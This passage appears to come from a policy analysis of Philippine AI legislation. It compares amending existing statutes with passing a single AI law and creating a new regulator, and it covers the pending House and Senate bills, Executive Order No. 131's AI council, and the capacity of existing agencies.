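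The substitute bill also divides responsibility among the companies involved by their role in the supply chain. A Philippine regulator would still find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the country. In practice, the borrower would have to pursue the local lender under either approach.

### The case for a single law

Salceda's explanatory note to House Bill 57 contradicts Ligot most directly. Salceda writes that the Data Privacy Act and the Cybercrime Prevention Act are "not designed to address autonomous decision-making", opaque algorithms or synthetic content, and he calls for one coherent law. Ligot accepts part of this, writing that few people in 2012 could have imagined today's AI models. But a law's age doesn't prove that Congress can't update it, and Ligot's proposed definition of automated decision-making would address one of the gaps Salceda identifies.

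Salceda's argument is stronger for harms that fall outside all four statutes. His bill would require the Department of Health to certify AI that diagnoses patients, and power grid operators to stress-test their AI systems. A faulty diagnosis or a blackout is not mainly a matter of privacy, cybercrime, copyright or employment. Congress could amend health and energy laws too, but each addition would complicate Ligot's plan and increase the risk of inconsistent definitions.

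In its *Position Paper on House Bills Promoting the Development and Regulation*, the Commission on Human Rights also recommends a single law, a "mother bill" that consolidates all AI legislation. The bill would require companies or agencies to assess a system's effects on human rights in advance, register AI systems and keep working to reduce bias. Most of these duties would apply before anyone complains, which matters for people who never learn that an algorithm affected them and so would never use a right to explanation.

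At the university forum, 40 of 49 respondents also chose a framework law over a sectoral law. A framework law sets general principles and leaves the details to agencies. The sample was small and self-selected, and the question did not offer Ligot's option of amending existing laws. The result shows that the substitute bill had support among people who follow the issue, but it does not show that they had considered and rejected his plan.

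The Foundation for Media Alternatives, a Philippine digital rights group, published a more mixed assessment on 30 October 2026. Participants in its two workshops thought the Data Privacy Act was of limited use in governing AI. The foundation compared seven House bills and found that some were inconsistent about which systems to register. It wants the law to list as high-risk the systems that reject applications for loans, jobs or services. It also wants foreign developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, to register a local representative. That requirement may not cover foreign developers of loan-scoring models, because a specialised scoring model may not be a foundation model.

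Other recommendations are closer to Ligot's approach. The foundation thinks agencies and companies can already do much under the Data Privacy Act, the Labor Code and environmental rules, and it favours amending labour and social protection rules. It did not publish the number of participants, and it cautions that its recommendations are not a consensus of the groups involved. Its report is useful evidence of the harms that activists and workers see, but not of how common those harms are.

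These positions are easier to combine than Ligot's headline suggests. Congress could put common definitions and duties for high-risk systems in one new law and amend the Intellectual Property Code separately. It could also put the borrower's rights in the Data Privacy Act and have the new law refer to them. Ligot's warning about redundancy would then be advice on drafting rather than a reason to reject every new AI law.

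### Copying the EU AI Act

Yanro Ferrer and Edsel Tupaz, fellows at AI Safety Diliman, have a separate objection to the bills. In the Inquirer's *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (2026), they argue that most House bills copy the structure of the European Union's AI Act by classifying systems by risk, requiring conformity assessments and putting special duties on powerful general-purpose models. The EU has its own AI developers, such as Mistral, and a market large enough to make foreign companies comply. The Philippines mostly deploys models from abroad, so duties on developers may bind almost nobody.

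Ferrer and Tupaz give the example of a lending platform that builds its own scoring model, uses it on borrowers and supplies it to banks. The platform is both developer and deployer, so it doesn't fit a rule that treats them as separate companies. Ferrer and Tupaz would instead attach duties to each activity. The platform would owe a borrower disclosure when it scores her and an explanation when it refuses her, and it would owe audits when it supplies the model to a bank.

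Benitez told the June summit that his team had compared foreign frameworks but had not copied them. The four risk tiers closely resemble the European ones, but the substitute bill presumes that disaster-warning systems are high-risk, which suits a country with frequent typhoons. It also divides responsibility by each company's role. That division answers part of the criticism, although its value will depend on whether one company can have several roles.

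Ligot's approach avoids some of this problem. The Data Privacy Act places its main duties on the organisation that controls personal data, which in the loan example is the Filipino lender. Ferrer and Tupaz also want to use existing agencies, with the central bank handling credit and the labour department handling algorithmic management. But they want AI legislation to give those agencies clear powers and to focus on the companies that use AI on Filipinos.

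According to *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, Vietnam's comprehensive AI law took effect in March 2026, while Singapore relies on strategies and model frameworks. Tupaz co-wrote that article too, so its doubts about a single comprehensive law are not independent support for his other criticisms. Singapore is a weak precedent for relying on guidance alone because its state is more capable than that of the Philippines.

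### The April 2026 column

On 10 April 2026 Ligot thanked the writer Noemi Dado for an article about "our work in AI regulation". He described the work as an effort to build rules that fit the Philippines, protect workers who may lose their jobs and make sure AI systems understand local languages. He warned that people would be left behind if "we rush or ignore the gaps", and that waiting too long would lose the chance to guide what comes next.

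He did not give the title of Dado's article, and his own part in the work is unclear. CirroLytix took part in discussions of the substitute bill. Claire Tayco, Carl Javier and Ivan Pulanco represented the company on panels at the university forum in May, but the policy brief does not name Ligot. The forum took place after his column, so it can't be the work he was describing.

The April column is compatible with his December position, because "AI rules" could mean amendments, agency regulations or industry codes. His warning against rushing also matches his earlier criticism of Congress. If he was helping to write the substitute bill, that would be harder to reconcile with his December position, though people often try to improve a bill they would not have chosen. In April he neither repeated nor withdrew his call to amend the four statutes.

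## The proposed AI regulator: a new body or stronger existing agencies

Ligot wants existing agencies to enforce AI rules, while the main bills in Congress would create a new regulator. In November 2026, President Marcos set up a council to coordinate the departments. This leaves existing agencies in charge, as Ligot wants, but doesn't give them the stronger legal powers his plan depends on.

### Ligot's position

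Ligot argues only briefly against a new regulator. In his December 2025 column, he listed "regulatory efficiency" as a benefit of amending old laws and said it would come from "empowering existing agencies instead of creating new bureaucracies". He named two such agencies, the National Privacy Commission and the cybercrime division of the National Bureau of Investigation.

Ligot did not discuss staff, budgets or which agency should lead when several could claim the role. He appears not to have commented publicly on any of the proposed AI commissions, on agency capacity or on Executive Order No. 131. His April 2026 column about his work on AI rules does not mention a regulator. His objection to "new bureaucracies" clearly covers a commission with its own staff and budget, but it is less clear whether he would object to a council of officials who already hold other posts.

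### Five proposals for a new body

| Proposal | Parent department | Powers | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission (Senate Bill 25) | DOST | Certifies and monitors AI risks; exclusive jurisdiction over AI | Under a department that runs AI programmes |
| Philippine Council on AI, with a separate AI Board (House Bill 13) | DICT for the council | Council sets policy; Board investigates, inspects and fines | President appoints the council's experts; agency heads form the Board |
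| Bureau of AI Systems (House Bill 57) | DICT | Writes binding rules, suspends systems, fines up to ₱5 million per violation | DICT secretary appoints the director and controls the bureau |
| AI Development Authority (House Bill 9582) | DOST | Part of a framework with stricter requirements for high-risk systems | Attached to the department, which usually allows more autonomy |
| Philippine AI Commission (substitute bill) | DICT | Regulates once it meets readiness standards | Under a department that runs AI programmes |

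Cayetano's Senate bill is the furthest from Ligot's position. Her commission would have "original and exclusive jurisdiction" over all AI matters, according to ABS-CBN, so cases would start there and no other agency could take them. The bill also includes an authorisation requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Act (AIRA/SBN-25) including authorisation of goods or services*. A single regulator would be easy for the public to find, but many complaints about personal data or credit now involve AI. If a borrower complained to the National Privacy Commission about her credit score, the lender could argue that the commission no longer had the power to hear the case.

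House Bill 13 separates policy from enforcement. In the text published as Policy Observatory's *HB-00013* (2025), the Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence is a panel of experts, including an ethicist, a robotics specialist and a psychologist, who receive an honorarium. They would write a governance framework, a code of ethics and rules against harmful uses. A separate AI Board could subpoena records, inspect companies' premises and appoint auditors to examine algorithms. Ferrer and Tupaz's Inquirer article criticises the council proposed in several bills as an advisory body with no enforcement powers. This describes the council fairly but leaves out House Bill 13's Board.

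The Board is close to what Ligot asked for, because its members are the heads of existing agencies: the DICT, the DOST, the DTI, the Intellectual Property Office, the National Privacy Commission and the National Intelligence Coordinating Agency. Its secretariat would come from their permanent staff. But the Board must act unanimously, so any one of the six could block a fine, even if their own agency's system was under investigation. The bill's penalties section also sets prison terms but no amounts for fines.

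House Bill 57 has the opposite problem, because it concentrates power in one official. It would put the bureau under the DICT secretary's "direct supervision and control". The bureau's interpretations of the law would bind other government offices unless the Supreme Court reversed them. Government agencies would have to register their AI systems with the bureau, and the DICT runs eGovPH, which has an AI assistant. The secretary would therefore be responsible for both the regulator and a system it regulates.

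House Bill 9582 would only attach its proposed authority to the DOST. Under Philippine administrative law, an attached agency coordinates policy with its department but mostly runs its own affairs, while the department's secretary can reverse the decisions of a bureau under direct control. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists this bill among those the House is merging, so the substitute bill's commission may replace the proposed authority.

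The substitute bill comes closest to dealing with the capacity problem. According to Bayoran in *Benitez pushes balanced AI regulation*, it would set up the Philippine AI Commission in phases and require it to meet operational readiness standards before using its powers. This should stop an unprepared regulator from making decisions it can't defend. But if companies' duties began before the commission was ready, they could go unenforced unless Congress had existing agencies enforce them in the meantime.

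The Commission on Human Rights (CHR) wants an independent oversight body. None of the five proposals fully provides one, because each ties the new body to a department or fills it with agency heads. Independence matters most when the government uses AI, for example in policing or deciding who receives benefits.

### What the university forum thought of a commission

The University of the Philippines held a live poll on the proposed commission at a forum on 26 May 2026. The organisers put 14 questions to 120 participants online and 18 in the room, drawn from government, industry, universities and civil society. UP CIDS, the university research centre that organised the forum, presented a policy brief on the results to the House working group on 13 July.

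A commission received 51% of the vote. Participants were more divided over where to place it: 39% chose the DICT, 35% the DOST and 17% the Office of the President. The brief recommended that the House reconsider the choice of parent department and secure funding for several years at a time.

This is weak evidence of support for a commission. Two of the other questions drew only 49 and 30 answers, and if a similar number of people answered this one, 51% is roughly 15 to 25 people. The result is more useful as a warning about the DICT, the parent department named in the substitute bill, because even in this group fewer than four in ten wanted it.

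### Executive Order No. 131

Marcos signed the order on 12 November 2026. It adopts a national AI governance framework and creates the National Artificial Intelligence Council to coordinate the work. The Executive Secretary, who heads the Office of the President, chairs the council, and the DEPDev secretary is vice chair. The council reports directly to the president, according to Newsbytes.PH, and the framework covers four areas:

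- ethics and principles;
- standards and assurance, which means checking that systems meet the standards;
- a risk-based policy toolkit;
- enabling resources.

DEPDev drafted the framework and had hoped to release it in September. Its secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, said Marcos had recommended changes to make the framework "more workable and flexible", according to the Inquirer's *AI governance framework coming*. The DOST and the DICT would keep running their own AI programmes under it.

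As chair, the Executive Secretary can settle disputes between departments on the president's behalf, whereas putting the DICT or the DOST in charge could have prolonged their rivalry over who leads. Business leaders had also asked for more coordination. Esguerra reports in *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce* that the Private Sector Advisory Council, which advises Marcos, proposed a National AI Implementation Task Force in August 2026. That task force would have sped up preparations for AI rather than regulated companies.

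The council almost certainly can't fine a company, since that would take a law. *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (Europa Press, 2026) lists its tasks as coordinating, facilitating and supervising the framework and other government AI programmes. *Marcos creates national AI council, adopts governance framework* (Daguno-Bersamina, 2026) similarly describes an inter-agency council that oversees the framework.

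The council could still influence binding rules by pressing departments to use the same definitions, or to write regulations under powers Congress has already given them. It would have less influence over the central bank, because the bank is independent of the president.

### The joint circular on government AI

Two existing agencies wrote AI rules for the public sector five months before the order. On 9 June 2026, the DICT and the Civil Service Commission, which oversees government personnel, issued Joint Memorandum Circular No. 003. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes it as a framework of principles for developing and using AI in government, with requirements on governance, accountability and data protection.

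The circular also affects some private companies, because agencies should make sure their suppliers meet the same standards. A company that sells a chatbot to a government department would have to follow the rules to keep its customer, but a private lender that uses AI to refuse loans would not, unless it also supplied AI to the government.

The order and the circular give Ligot about half of what he asked for. They rely on existing departments, as he wanted, and create no regulator with its own inspectors. But he also wanted Congress to empower those departments by writing new rights and duties into the statutes. An executive order can't amend a statute, so a Filipino whose loan application is rejected by software has the same statutory rights as before.

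### Can existing agencies do the work?

The National Privacy Commission is Ligot's best example. He calls its AI advisories "soft guidance", which is fair where they go beyond the Data Privacy Act but understates the commission's existing powers. Companies must comply with the act when they use personal data to train and test AI, and the registration rule that Conventus Law describes is also mandatory. Ferrer and Tupaz mention a case in which the commission acted because the alleged harm fell within its privacy mandate.

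The central bank is another example of why experience in a sector matters. It asks financial institutions to follow AI principles of sustainability, transparency, accountability, responsibility and security. A related memorandum on the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI (the most advanced models) recommends preparations such as stronger authentication and incident response plans. A new AI commission would need time to learn enough about banking to write comparable advice. But because the principles are nonbinding, they don't show whether the bank can enforce the AI guidance it writes.

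The strongest evidence against Ligot's plan is that agencies may not have the staff to carry it out. Enriquez argued in Fulcrum in 2025 that they lack people, especially technical experts, which reduces their ability to implement new laws. He gave no figures, so the size of the shortage is unclear. Ligot's plan would probably worsen the shortage at first. If Congress added a right to explanation, lawyers at the privacy commission could order a lender to explain why it refused a loan. But the commission would need people who can test the lender's model to find out whether the explanation was true, or whether the model marked down applicants from poorer provinces.

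Money is a problem for both approaches. Three of the five proposed bodies would be under the DICT, which already struggles to pay for cloud space, so a commission there might have to compete with the government's online services for funds. House Bill 13 leaves the amount of funding to each year's national budget, so Congress could create the bill's council and Board and then fail to fund them.

Government research centres have also struggled to last. Franz de Leon, who directs the DOST's Advanced Science and Technology Institute, said that AI projects had too often depended on temporary funding or specific teams. "The challenge was never ambition. It was continuity," he said in DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program with R&D Prototypes*. The DOST opened a National AI Center for Research and Innovation in February 2026 to address this problem.

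According to *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, that was less than two years after the DTI launched its own Center for AI Research, which the education department has since taken over. A new body may therefore repeat the problem it is meant to solve. The DOST programme trained more than 400 people in its first year, but a regulator would have to compete for them with companies that can pay more.

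Overlapping mandates are a weakness in Ligot's plan that he does not address. Before the 2025 elections, the Commission on Elections banned deepfakes made for disinformation, and the DICT said it was preparing a similar directive. Enriquez warned that rules made agency by agency could become convoluted. Ligot's amendments would spread AI powers across privacy, cybercrime, intellectual property and labour agencies, although his own company's round table had listed fragmented mandates among the country's problems. The new council could make his plan more workable by deciding which agency leads.

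In the short run, Ligot has a good case for strengthening existing agencies, because a new one could take years to start work. Congress passed the Data Privacy Act in 2012, but the National Privacy Commission did not begin work until 2016. If an AI commission took as long, a law passed in 2027 would not produce a working regulator until 2031. But this history also weakens his objection to new bureaucracies, because the National Privacy Commission, the agency he most wants to strengthen, was itself new ten years ago.

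Ferrer and Tupaz suggest using existing agencies now without ruling out a commission later. Under an executive order, agencies would assess the risks of AI in their own sectors and build registries of the systems in use, then hand these over to a central authority once one existed. They acknowledge that the agencies would need each other's help. For example, the labour department would need the DICT's technical skills to oversee software that manages workers.

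A shared team of AI auditors would be a practical way to provide that help. The privacy commission, the labour department and the central bank could all call on it while keeping their own legal powers. This would cost less than a full commission and would largely answer the objection about staff. The team would still need a permanent budget, and Congress would have to pass the amendments Ligot wants before the auditors' findings could support the new rights he proposes.
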